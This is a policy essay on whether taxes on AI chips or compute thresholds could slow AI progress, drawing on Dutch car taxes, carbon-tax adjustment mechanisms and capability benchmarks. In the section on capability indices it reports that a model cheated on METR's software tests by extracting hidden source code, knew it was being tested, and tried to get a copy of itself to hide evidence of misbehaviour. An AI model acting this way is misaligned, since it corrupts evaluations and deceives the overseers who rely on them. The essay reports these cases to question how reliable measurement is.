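If compute-saving research responded to prices the way energy research does, a 25% chip tax that made computing 12.5% more expensive would increase that research by about 7%. This estimate is probably too high, because energy research could draw inventors from other fields, whereas AI developers already devote much of their research to getting more out of each operation.

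### Staying below a threshold

Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, notes that economic models generally predict more innovation from a tax than from a rule that prescribes what each firm must do. A firm saves money on every taxed unit it avoids, but usually gains nothing by doing better than a fixed standard requires.

A compute threshold is a weak incentive for the same reason. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations could get below the European threshold with about two months of ordinary progress. A developer planning 10^26 would need about two years of progress and would fall behind its rivals if it waited. A developer planning 3 × 10^24 is already exempt.

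Even the first developer doesn't have to improve its methods. It could accept a slightly weaker model, or train for less time and let the model reason longer when it answers, since run-time computing doesn't count.

If many developers were limiting training compute to stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, there should be an unusual number of models just under it. Public estimates of training compute are too rough to reveal such a cluster. The individual cases in Epoch AI's data don't look like avoidance either. DeepSeek-V3 is much further below the threshold than it needed to be to avoid European duties, and Aramco's model is just above it, although a slightly shorter training run would have exempted it. So the public figures provide no good evidence of avoidance, but they can't rule it out.

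### Did export controls make DeepSeek efficient?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and many people credit this with making Chinese developers more efficient. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called DeepSeek's efficiency "likely a knock-on effect" of the controls. UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* gives the usual account, in which the company started with 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, needed more to compete, and had to find better training methods.

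*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, against 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Llama took about 11 times as many chip-hours and about 11 times as many operations, so each chip performed about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per hour in both cases. DeepSeek therefore saved chip time by needing fewer operations, not by getting more work out of each chip.

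It is much less clear whether the shortage caused this. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He was describing a handicap, but handicaps can also force people to economise. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that he later blamed a lack of computing resources for all of China's shortfall in talent, models and applications. Those remarks come from unconfirmed minutes of an investor meeting, where he had an obvious reason to stress the need for chips.

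Timing doesn't settle whether the controls made DeepSeek efficient, because the company didn't exist before them. The hedge fund High-Flyer announced its move into large models in April 2023, and Liang said in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that it had created a new company to do this. Many of the fund's original staff had already worked on AI. In testimony to Congress, Allen traced some of DeepSeek's methods to High-Flyer's earlier research on machine learning and efficient computing. A trading firm with those skills might have built an efficient model even with plenty of chips.

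DeepSeek also borrowed most of its methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 pre-training innovations in DeepSeek-V3, of which the company developed only five. Seven of the other twelve came from American and European companies, which the controls didn't restrict.

The rate of improvement was not clearly unusual either. DeepSeek-V3's yearly efficiency gain over GPT-4 was close to the historical rate. Its elevenfold saving over Llama 3.1 405B, released only five months earlier, implies a much faster rate, but Meta had chosen a design that uses every parameter for every token. Alibaba faced the same export controls, and its Qwen2.5-72B had a smaller yearly gain over GPT-4 than DeepSeek-V3 did. To separate the effect of scarcity from ordinary progress, researchers would have to compare similar Chinese and American developers before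 and after October 2022, using better compute figures than are publicly available.

### Research uses compute too

Researchers have to test new methods by training models with them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models. A chip tax would make such experiments more expensive.

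Barnett tried to measure how much computing the successful ideas needed. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Transformer to ways of splitting a training run across many chips. For each, he added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and, where he could, recorded the speed of the hardware. Nine innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers needed many chips for a short test but didn't have to train a whole model.

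Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap. About half used no more operations than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half could have been developed on hardware no faster than eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically unless they are very tight, and that export controls are unlikely to slow research on methods in China.

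That conclusion depends heavily on older innovations. Among those that needed more than a negligible amount of computing, the number of operations grew about 2.5× a year. Sorting his list by date shows the difference:

| Year of innovation | Number in the list | Needed at most 10^22 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2022 | 22 | 19 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 |
| 2024 | 8 | 1 |

A cap of 10^22 operations on each project would have ruled out almost every innovation of this kind from 2024, unless researchers had found ways to test the same ideas with less computing. Barnett thinks they often could have, because computing was plentiful when they did the work. He estimates that if the trend continued to 2028, the typical innovation would take 10^24 operations, and a cap at that level might slow research.

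A tax is a much weaker obstacle than a cap, because the sums involved are too small to make a serious AI company abandon a promising idea. At $2 an hour for an H100, 10^22 operations cost about $14,000. The most expensive innovation in Barnett's list, at 3.85 × 10^23 operations, would cost about $535,000, and a 25% chip tax would add roughly $67,000. All the experiments in the list together come to about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or $2 million.

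But published experiments are only a small part of the cost. Barnett's figures leave out failed ideas, most large-scale tests, post-training and everything closed companies keep secret. A company that spends billions on experiments would run fewer of them if each cost more.

A compute threshold has no such effect. Every innovation in the list took less than 4% of the compute set by the European threshold, so researchers can keep experimenting freely below it.

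### Can researchers replace compute?

A company facing more expensive chips could hire more people to design better experiments or choose more carefully which ones to run. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, written σ. If σ is well above 1, labour can largely replace compute. If it is close to 0, the company needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs drivers and taxis.

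Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as computing got cheaper relative to wages:

ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

This gave σ = 2.58, which means that compute and labour are good substitutes. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, so the number of large experiments matters more than the number of operations. Under that assumption, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

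The two answers differ because an operation kept getting cheaper while a large experiment kept getting more expensive. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They also had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute in every company and every year. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments implies that research used nine times as much compute as training, although the two figures probably define research differently. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, or asking managers what they would do with twice as much of either.

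This uncertainty matters less for a tax than for a strict cap. Suppose computing makes up two thirds of a fixed research budget. If its price doubles, research effort falls by 31% when σ is 2.58 and by 40% when σ is 0. If a cap instead cuts research compute tenfold and the staff stays the same, effort falls by 68% when σ is 2.58 and by 90% when σ is 0. Hiring more people would help in the first case but not in the second.

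AI systems may soon do much of the researchers' work, but they also run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The more research AI does, the less a company can escape a chip tax by replacing computing with labour.

Expensive computing could also change which methods researchers look for. Gundlach and colleagues showed that the biggest past improvements helped large training runs most. Cunningham and colleagues offer two explanations. The best methods may need scale, in which case limiting compute would also limit the gains from new methods. Or companies may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. In that case, a tax or cap could shift research towards methods that work well in small runs, which are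 the hardest to catch with a compute threshold.

### How the delay changes

A rough calculation can combine the two effects. Let e be the response of compute-saving research to the price of computing, and s the share of research costs that goes to computing. Let r be the return to research, meaning the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort is 1% higher for good. If a tax multiplies the cost of computing by m, and a company's research budget stays the same:

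change in research effort = m^(e − s)

change in efficiency = m^(r × (e − s))

new delay = old delay × (1 + r × (s − e))

Popp's energy estimates give e ≈ 0.59. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts s at about two thirds. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and efficiency have both grown about 3× a year, which implies that r is about 1.

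The table applies these values to a developer with a fixed budget, assuming that methods would improve 3× a year without a tax and that chips make up half the cost of computing.

| Chip tax | No effect on research | More compute-saving research only | Dearer experiments only | Both effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0 months | 0.4 months | 1.7 months | 1.1 months |
| 100% | 3.6 months | 1.5 months | 6.0 months | 3.9 months |
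| 200% | 6.1 months | 2.5 months | 10.2 months | 6.6 months |

With both effects included, the delay is about 8% longer than the simple formula gives. The effects nearly cancel partly by luck, since the value of e comes from energy patents of the 1970s and 1980s, and the value of r comes from a calibration that Cunningham and colleagues call very rough.

The true delay is probably longer than the one in the last column. AI companies have less room than energy inventors had to shift research towards saving the expensive input, so e is probably below 0.59. If e were half as large, a 25% tax would cause a delay of about 1.4 months and a 200% tax about 8.4 months. If AI did nearly all the research, s would approach 1 and the delays would be longer still.

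These are long-run figures. Companies can cut experiments as soon as chips become more expensive, but fewer or different experiments take time to change the methods they use. A tax that lasted only a few months would therefore have little effect on efficiency in either direction.

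## Can a tax rate follow capability instead of price?

A government taxes a chip when it is sold, but capability belongs to the models that developers later train on it, often with methods unknown at the time of sale. If methods improve 3× a year, then five years after the sale each operation on the chip achieves as much as 243 operations did at the start. No rate set at the sale can allow for that, so the most a legislature can do is update the rate for later buyers as AI improves.

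A tax rate could follow capability by rising on a fixed schedule, by tracking estimates of algorithmic efficiency, by tracking a capability index, or by jumping when evaluators find a particular ability. The fixed schedule and the jump could work for limited purposes. A rate tied to an index would be open to constant dispute, because in 2026 good tests of the same model gave results that differed severalfold.

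### How far the rate would have to move

A modest aim would be to keep the tax on a given capability the same in dollars:

rate = first rate × A × H

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the number of operations a dollar buys grows 1.3×, a 25% chip tax has to rise to 97.5% after one year and 380% after two to keep the tax on a given capability constant. A model that needs $100 million of chips in the first year needs only $25.6 million a year later, so the developer pays about $25 million in tax in either year.

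Keeping the total cost of the capability from falling is a stricter aim, and it would require the far higher rates worked out earlier. To offset two years of gains, the tax would have to multiply training costs by about 15 if methods improve 3× a year, 61 if they improve 6×, and 6,000 if they improve 60×. In the 60× case, the tax on a $30,000 chip would be about $365 million.

If a legislature misjudges the annual rate of progress, the error compounds in the second year. The table gives the cost of reaching a fixed capability after two years, relative to the initial cost, under a tax meant to keep that cost constant.

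| Rate the law assumes | True rate 3× | True rate 6× | True rate 60× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | Unchanged | 1/4 | 1/400 |
| 6× a year | 4 times | Unchanged | 1/100 |
| 60× a year | 400 times | 100 times | Unchanged |

Even the two more plausible rates, 3× and 6×, lead to a fourfold error in either direction.

### A schedule written into the law

With a fixed schedule, nobody has to measure anything after the law passes:

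rate after t years = first rate × (yearly factor)^t

If the factor is 2, the rate rises from 25% to 50% after one year and to 200% after three. On a $30,000 chip, the first year's increase raises the tax from $7,500 to $15,000. In the low case for progress, the tax on a given capability after three years would be about 13% of its original amount, compared with less than 2% under a constant 25% rate.

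Unlike a constant tax, a rising one also slows the pace of progress for as long as it keeps rising. By the delay formula, a 25% tax delays a developer with a fixed budget by about one month and a 200% tax by about six, so the developer would lose another five months over the three years of the schedule. But buyers would know the dates of the increases in advance. Ordering just before the second increase would save $15,000 a chip, so companies would buy early on a large scale.

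The Netherlands has long used a schedule of this kind for its purchase tax on cars, the bpm, which depends on how much carbon dioxide a car emits per kilometre. New cars emit less each year, so a fixed scale would bring in less and less money. Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Tariffs on private vehicle and motorcycle tax (bpm) going up* reports that, to correct for this, the emission limits of the tax bands fell by 1.55% and the charges per gram rose by 1.57% in 2026, with slightly smaller changes to follow in 2027 and 2028.

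Suppose a simplified version of the tax has one band and charges €100 for every gram above 100, so a car that emits 130 grams owes €3,000. A year later, the same model emits 1.55% less, or about 128 grams. The limit has fallen to 98.45 grams and the charge per gram has risen to €101.57, so the tax is still €3,000.

Parliament writes these steps into law a few years at a time, and an earlier set turned out to be badly wrong. According to the government's 2011 explanatory memorandum, in Tweede Kamer's *Wet uitwerking autobrief*, officials had assumed emissions would fall 2.8% a year, but they fell 6.1% a year from 2007 to 2010. After three years, emissions were only about 10% lower than assumed, but very economical cars were exempt from the tax, and the exemption limit was fixed. The exempt share of new cars had reached about a quarter when the government ordered a study and a third by the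 time the study was under way. The researchers expected it to pass 60% by 2015 without a change.

The government responded with a steeper schedule that lowered the highest exempt emissions for petrol cars from 110 grams to 82 by 2015, according to CBS's *Fuel-efficient cars*. The Dutch could repair their mistake because it was small. But if a chip tax schedule assumed that methods improve 3× a year and the true rate was 6×, then after three years the tax on a given capability would be an eighth of what legislators intended.

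### Following measured efficiency

Officials could estimate A and H each year and apply the formula above, rather than guess years ahead. The Dutch do something close to this when they prepare a new schedule, and *Analyse omvang autonome vergroening 2026-2028* (2025) describes their method. Analysts compare the emissions of cars of the same make, model and weight from one year to the next. This excludes the effect of buyers switching to more economical models, because the government had decided not to raise the tax in response to behaviour it wanted to encourage. The analysts also use European data, since Dutch tax breaks distort the Dutch market.

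Both choices would make sense for a chip tax. Instead of "same make, model and weight", the comparison would hold capability fixed, and the compute needed to reach that capability would give A. Data from many countries would reduce the tax's influence on the estimate but not remove it, because methods spread across borders.

The Dutch forecasts were much more precise than the one for AI. When the Dutch analysts tested their preferred model on past years, its typical error was 1.5% one year ahead and 4.3% three years ahead. A simpler model was off by about 15%, so the choice of method mattered even there. For AI, Epoch AI's guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Across that interval, the formula would raise a 25% rate to between 65% and 1,625% the next year, which is a tax of $19,500 to $487,500 on a $30,000 chip.

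An AI institute or a statistical office would have to choose one figure from that range, and every chip buyer would have a reason to challenge it. The agency could improve its estimate by paying for its own training experiments, but small experiments can miss gains that appear only at large scale. Its figure would also be out of date, because it can't observe how little compute followers need to match a model until they have matched it.

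#### What computer price indices can do

Hardware is much easier to handle. Statisticians have long needed to separate the price of a computer from its quality, and the US Commerce Department has used quality-adjusted computer prices in its national accounts since 1985. The usual method is called hedonic, and fits an equation to the prices of many machines:

ln(price) = constant + b × ln(speed) + c × ln(memory) + effect of the year

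The coefficients b and c measure how much more buyers pay for a faster machine or one with more memory. The year effect measures how the price of a machine of the same quality changes. By this measure, computer prices typically fell by more than 10% a year in the late twentieth century, even when advertised prices hardly changed.

A percentage tax could rise as the quality-adjusted price falls:

rate = first rate ÷ price index

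Suppose next year's chip is 1.7 times as fast as the $30,000 chip and costs $39,200. If speed is the only measure of quality, the price per unit of quality has fallen by 23%, so the index is 0.77 and the tax rate rises from 25% to 32.5%. The buyer owes about $12,750, the same as under a performance-based tax of $7.50 per trillion FLOP/s.

One advantage of the index over that tax is that legislators don't have to decide how much memory or 8-bit speed should count, because the prices buyers pay determine the weights. A tax on speed would treat the H100 and the H200 alike, while a hedonic index would account for the H200's better memory.

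The formula does not distinguish scarcity from quality. If chip prices had risen as much as H100 rents did in the year to October 2026 (about 61%), it would have cut the tax from 25% to about 15.5% during a buying rush. A rule that never lets the rate fall would prevent this. However it is designed, the index tracks H and not A, which is the larger part of the problem.

### Following a capability index

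The third design replaces both estimates with a score for what AI models can do. The best-known candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now builds from 41 benchmarks. By itself, a value on the index is "an abstract number", so the law would have to convert it into a tax.

On the scale behind the index, the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 brought a gain of about 0.43 a year. Dividing a gain by 0.168, the effect of compute that Ho and colleagues estimated, gives the logarithm of the growth in effective compute, which suggests this rule:

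rate = first rate × e^(gain in the index ÷ 0.168)

A gain of 0.43 in a year multiplies the rate by about 13, so a 25% tax becomes about 330%. That is more than three times the 97.5% needed to keep the tax on a given capability constant. The best models improve partly because their developers buy more computing, so the rule raises the tax for more computing as well as for better methods.

Legislators would probably prefer a simpler, linear rule, such as ten percentage points of tax for each 0.1 on the index, which would make the rate 68% after a year. But the rate would soon fall behind, because each 0.1 increase in the index represents the same percentage increase in effective compute.

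Under the exponential rule, an error of 0.05, or about six weeks of progress, changes the tax by a third. The events of 2026 suggest that real errors could be much larger.

#### Three answers for one model

The evaluation organisation METR (2026) measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more than any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

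| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest. If a law added five percentage points to a chip tax each time the horizon doubled, the tax rate would differ by about 23 points depending on how cheating is treated. On Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter to October 2026, that difference would be about $25 billion.

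The test is also running out of hard tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so any estimate of a longer horizon rests on very little evidence.

#### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for OpenAI's newest flagship, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each score comes from a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations, as OpenAI's own products can.

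The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. With no reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness and 35.2% on the standard one. With a little reasoning, it scored only 17.5% on the standard harness. A tax of one percentage point per point of score could therefore have been anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% for the same model, depending on the settings.

People were already confusing the two harnesses when no tax was at stake. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that Sol did three times as well under settings OpenAI chose.

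A law could make the tax predictable by naming one harness and one set of settings, but that harness might stop reflecting how people use the models. By another measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the step from Sol to Astra was fairly small. Astra scored six points higher than Sol, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

#### Full marks and moving scales

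A tax tied to a single benchmark stops rising once models reach the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a legislature would have to replace the benchmark almost every term.

The post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off between precision and range. A thousand questions of similar difficulty measure capability precisely, but only near that difficulty, while questions of widely varying difficulty cover a large range with much more noise.

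Composite indices avoid the ceiling by adding harder benchmarks as models max out the old ones, but their past scores can change. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Such revisions are normal in research, but a tax office would have to decide whether companies that bought chips under the old score were owed refunds.

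A single score also doesn't show which abilities have improved. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives the example that most people solve abstract puzzles almost perfectly but score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can rank both correctly, so the post replaces it with four. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, but a government worried about biological weapons would learn little from either.

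#### Who would hide capability, and who would pay

People have a reason to manipulate a measurement when money depends on it. Carmakers such as Volkswagen used software to cheat on emissions tests, and European regulators brought in a more realistic test after the cheating was exposed. DutchNews.nl's *More realistic emission tests trigger steep rise in car purchase tax* (2018) reports that the Dutch car purchase tax (bpm) then rose by about €2,100 for a typical Peugeot and €15,000 for one BMW. The cars had not become dirtier. Plug-in hybrids needed a separate tax rate for a while because, according to *Private vehicle and motorcycle tax (bpm) for plug-in hybrid cars changes*, they often emit more on the road than in the test.

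AI developers would have easier options than rigging software. They could submit a model with a poor harness, limit its reasoning, or delay its release. At the latest quarterly rate, Nvidia's data center revenue is about $430 billion a year, so an extra ten points of tax would cost buyers $43 billion a year if they kept buying the same number of chips. A developer that buys a tenth of those chips would save $4.3 billion a year by keeping the index low enough to avoid the increase. Companies now compete to publish high scores, but that incentive would only partly offset the tax savings.

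A company that already owns most of the chips it needs might instead gain from publishing an impressive score, because it would pay little of the resulting tax increase while its rivals would pay a lot.

Independent testing helps, but testers depend on the companies for access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also found that Sol was well aware of being tested, and OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model is showing everything it can do, although none of this was an attempt to appear weaker.

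Even an honest index could be unfair, since one developer's breakthrough would increase the tax on a hospital's chips. The best defence is that chips are general-purpose, so any of them can run next year's methods and becomes more useful for dangerous purposes as well as harmless ones. But most buyers will never train an advanced model, and they can't reduce their tax by behaving better. Dutch car buyers can reduce theirs by picking a cleaner car, because the vehicle authority registers the emissions of each type, as Belastingdienst's *How to calculate BPM for a passenger car?* explains. A chip tax could refund buyers who do no frontier training, but then officials would have to know what each buyer uses its chips for.

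### Letting the tax correct itself

Carbon taxes face a related difficulty, because nobody can predict exactly how much a given tax will reduce emissions. Metcalf proposed a tax that adjusts automatically. In his example, the rate rises 4% a year above inflation as long as total emissions stay within a target, and 10% a year when they exceed it. Resources for the Future's *An Emissions Assurance Mechanism* describes a later version, with a standard increase of 5% and a path to US energy emissions 45% below 2005 levels by 2035.

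The United States has no national carbon tax, so the evidence for these mechanisms comes mostly from models. Resources for the Future's *Carbon Tax Adjustment Mechanisms (TAMs)* examined a 2018 bill that would have added $2 to the tax every two years if emissions were too high. This raised the chance of meeting the bill's target from 54% to 72%, at an extra cost of about $1 per ton of emissions avoided. Small, frequent steps worked better than large, rare ones, and the starting rate mattered more than the adjustments. *Designing and Evaluating a US Carbon Tax Adjustment Mechanism* (Hafstead and Williams, 2020) adds that most design choices improve some outcomes and worsen others.

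Switzerland has used such a rule. Its carbon levy was 36 francs per ton in 2012 and would rise to 60 in 2014 if 2012 emissions exceeded 79% of their 1990 level (Hafstead, Metcalf and Williams, 2017, *Adding Quantity Certainty to a Carbon Tax Through a Tax Adjustment Mechanism*). They did, so the levy rose. Later triggers raised it to 84 francs in 2016 and 96 in 2018, without a new vote each time.

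Hafstead and colleagues also suggest a smoother rule, in which the increase depends on the size of the miss and can't exceed 100%:

increase in rate = the smaller of 100% and α × (E − T) ÷ T

E is the measured quantity, T is the target, and α sets how strongly the tax responds. If α is 10, emissions 3% above target raise the tax by 30%.

For a chip tax, E could be the yearly growth in effective compute per dollar. Suppose the target is 2×, α is 1, and the true figure is 3.9×. Growth exceeds the target by 95%, so a 25% tax rises to about 49% after a year. If methods improve 6× or 60× a year instead, the cap of one doubling a year limits the rate to 50%. The cap is the best idea that chip taxes could borrow from this work, because it limits the damage from a bad estimate.

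The self-correction of a carbon tax doesn't carry over to a chip tax. Raising a carbon tax reduces emissions, which brings them back towards their target, but raising a chip tax barely slows the leaders. If a leader's budget triples every year and it is three months ahead of the target path, a 25% tax would have to rise to about 216% to bring it back. With smaller increases, the leader would stay ahead, and the tax would go up again every year for everyone.

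### A jump when evaluators find a dangerous ability

The last design leaves the rate alone until something specific happens:

rate = 25% before evaluators find the ability, 100% afterwards

If they find it on 1 July, the tax on a $30,000 chip rises from $7,500 in June to $30,000 in July. Under the earlier delay formulas, the increase delays a follower with a fixed budget by another 2.5 months and a leader with a fast-growing budget by about another 1.4 months. The leader already has the ability, so the tax mainly slows the ability's spread.

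A yes-or-no finding is easier to make than a score. METR could not say whether Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or 270 hours, but it still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying partly on other test results and the long-term trend. Experts will disagree about borderline cases, but they have only one question to settle, and a small error in a score doesn't automatically change the tax.

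Somebody has to make the finding, but in the United States an agency probably couldn't also set the rate. Hafstead and colleagues think that Congress would not willingly delegate that power and that delegation might be unconstitutional. Environmental Defense Fund (2016) warns that it could also make rates less predictable. It would be better for Congress to write both rates into the law and have the agency make only the finding. Precedents include a tax credit for hybrid cars that depended on how many the manufacturer had already sold.

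The main weakness is that the developer could order its chips before submitting the model for evaluation, since it usually knows about a new ability before the evaluators do. On an order of 100,000 chips, that would save $2.25 billion. The law could apply the higher rate to all chips delivered after the finding, whenever the buyer ordered them. This would reduce the savings but not the incentive to delay testing.

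### Is a wrong tax worse than a wrong threshold?

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways to control something harmful when the regulator doesn't know what control will cost. It can set a price, such as a tax, and let companies decide how much to do. Or it can set a quantity and let the cost of meeting it vary. For straight-line costs and benefits, he found:

advantage of a price = variance × (c − b) ÷ (2 × c²)

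The variance measures the regulator's uncertainty about costs. The cost of each additional unit of restraint rises at rate c, and its benefit falls at rate b. If c is 2 and b is 1, the price is better by an eighth of the variance, and if c is 1 and b is 2, the quantity is better by half the variance. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) shows that each jurisdiction can apply the same test when several regulate independently and their uncertainties are unrelated.

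A tax on AI training is the better choice if each further increase in training does about the same additional harm. A limit is better if harm rises steeply beyond some level of training, for instance where a model becomes able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the tax were slightly too low, developers could pay it and train past the dangerous level.

The comparison fits a hard cap on training, like the one in Barnett's plan for a halt. It fits existing thresholds less well, because developers are allowed to cross them if they accept the duties that follow. Weitzman's formula also leaves out how the effects of a tax rate and a cap measured in operations both change as methods improve.

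Comparing the actual mistakes is more useful. The next table does this for a 25% or 100% tax and a threshold that is wrong by a factor of four. Its figures are based on Nvidia's latest sales, assuming that methods improve 3× a year and that compliance costs $1 million per model.

| Mistake | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Tax of 100% where 25% was right | Buyers pay up to $323 billion a year too much |
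| Tax of 25% where 100% was right | Leaders reach a capability about six weeks sooner |
| Threshold four times too low | About nine more new models a year, costing $9 million |
| Threshold four times too high | Followers can reproduce a dangerous ability unexamined about 15 months sooner |

A tax and a threshold both do the most harm when they are set too high. An excessive tax raises costs for everyone who uses computing. Setting the threshold too high does almost no harm until a dangerous model escapes examination, but the harm could then be enormous. Officials who are unsure about efficiency should therefore lean towards a low tax and a low threshold. The case for a low threshold is stronger still because nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public.

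The ability to revise a policy also affects the comparison. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest) considers permits that companies can save or borrow across years. If companies expect a tighter limit next year, permits become more expensive now, and the government can use that price change to get the right result in every period. A tax that stays fixed between revisions has no such effect, and buyers who expect an increase buy chips early. Political interference in the updates could reverse the advantage of permits. Compute thresholds also lack this advantage, since no one can trade the right to train below them.

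A government could also combine a quota with a tax. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (1997) found that a strict emissions target worked much better when companies could exceed it by paying a high price. For chips, this would mean giving each company a quota and charging a very high tax on purchases above it. The tax would put a known limit on the cost of setting the quota too low, but the quota would still have to shrink as methods improved.

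### Which design suits which aim

A tax meant to raise revenue does not need to follow capability. Revenue from a fixed percentage tax grows with chip sales, and a rate that rose with algorithmic efficiency would soon deter the purchases being taxed.

A government that wants to tax computing power consistently can use a quality-adjusted price index, with a rule against automatic rate cuts during shortages. Statistical offices already know how to build such an index from information available when a chip is sold. The index would adjust the tax for better hardware but not for better AI methods, which multiply what the same computing power can achieve by three or more each year.

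A legislated schedule is the most practical way to slow AI modestly. It should start at the rate legislators want, rise in small and frequent steps, and be reviewed at least every two years. The Dutch review their schedule less often, but errors about AI build up much faster. An estimate of A could inform each review, provided that no single estimate changed the rate automatically. The schedule would probably fall behind, and legislators would have to accept a tax that slows progress a little but doesn't prevent any capability from being developed.

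The two-rate design suits a government that wants more time to respond to a specific discovery. A few extra months are useful only if officials have already planned how to use them, and if the danger were severe, a limit on large training runs would gain that time more directly. Capability indices can help officials decide when to examine a model more closely, but they are not reliable enough to set a tax when $25 billion a quarter depends on how testers count cheating.
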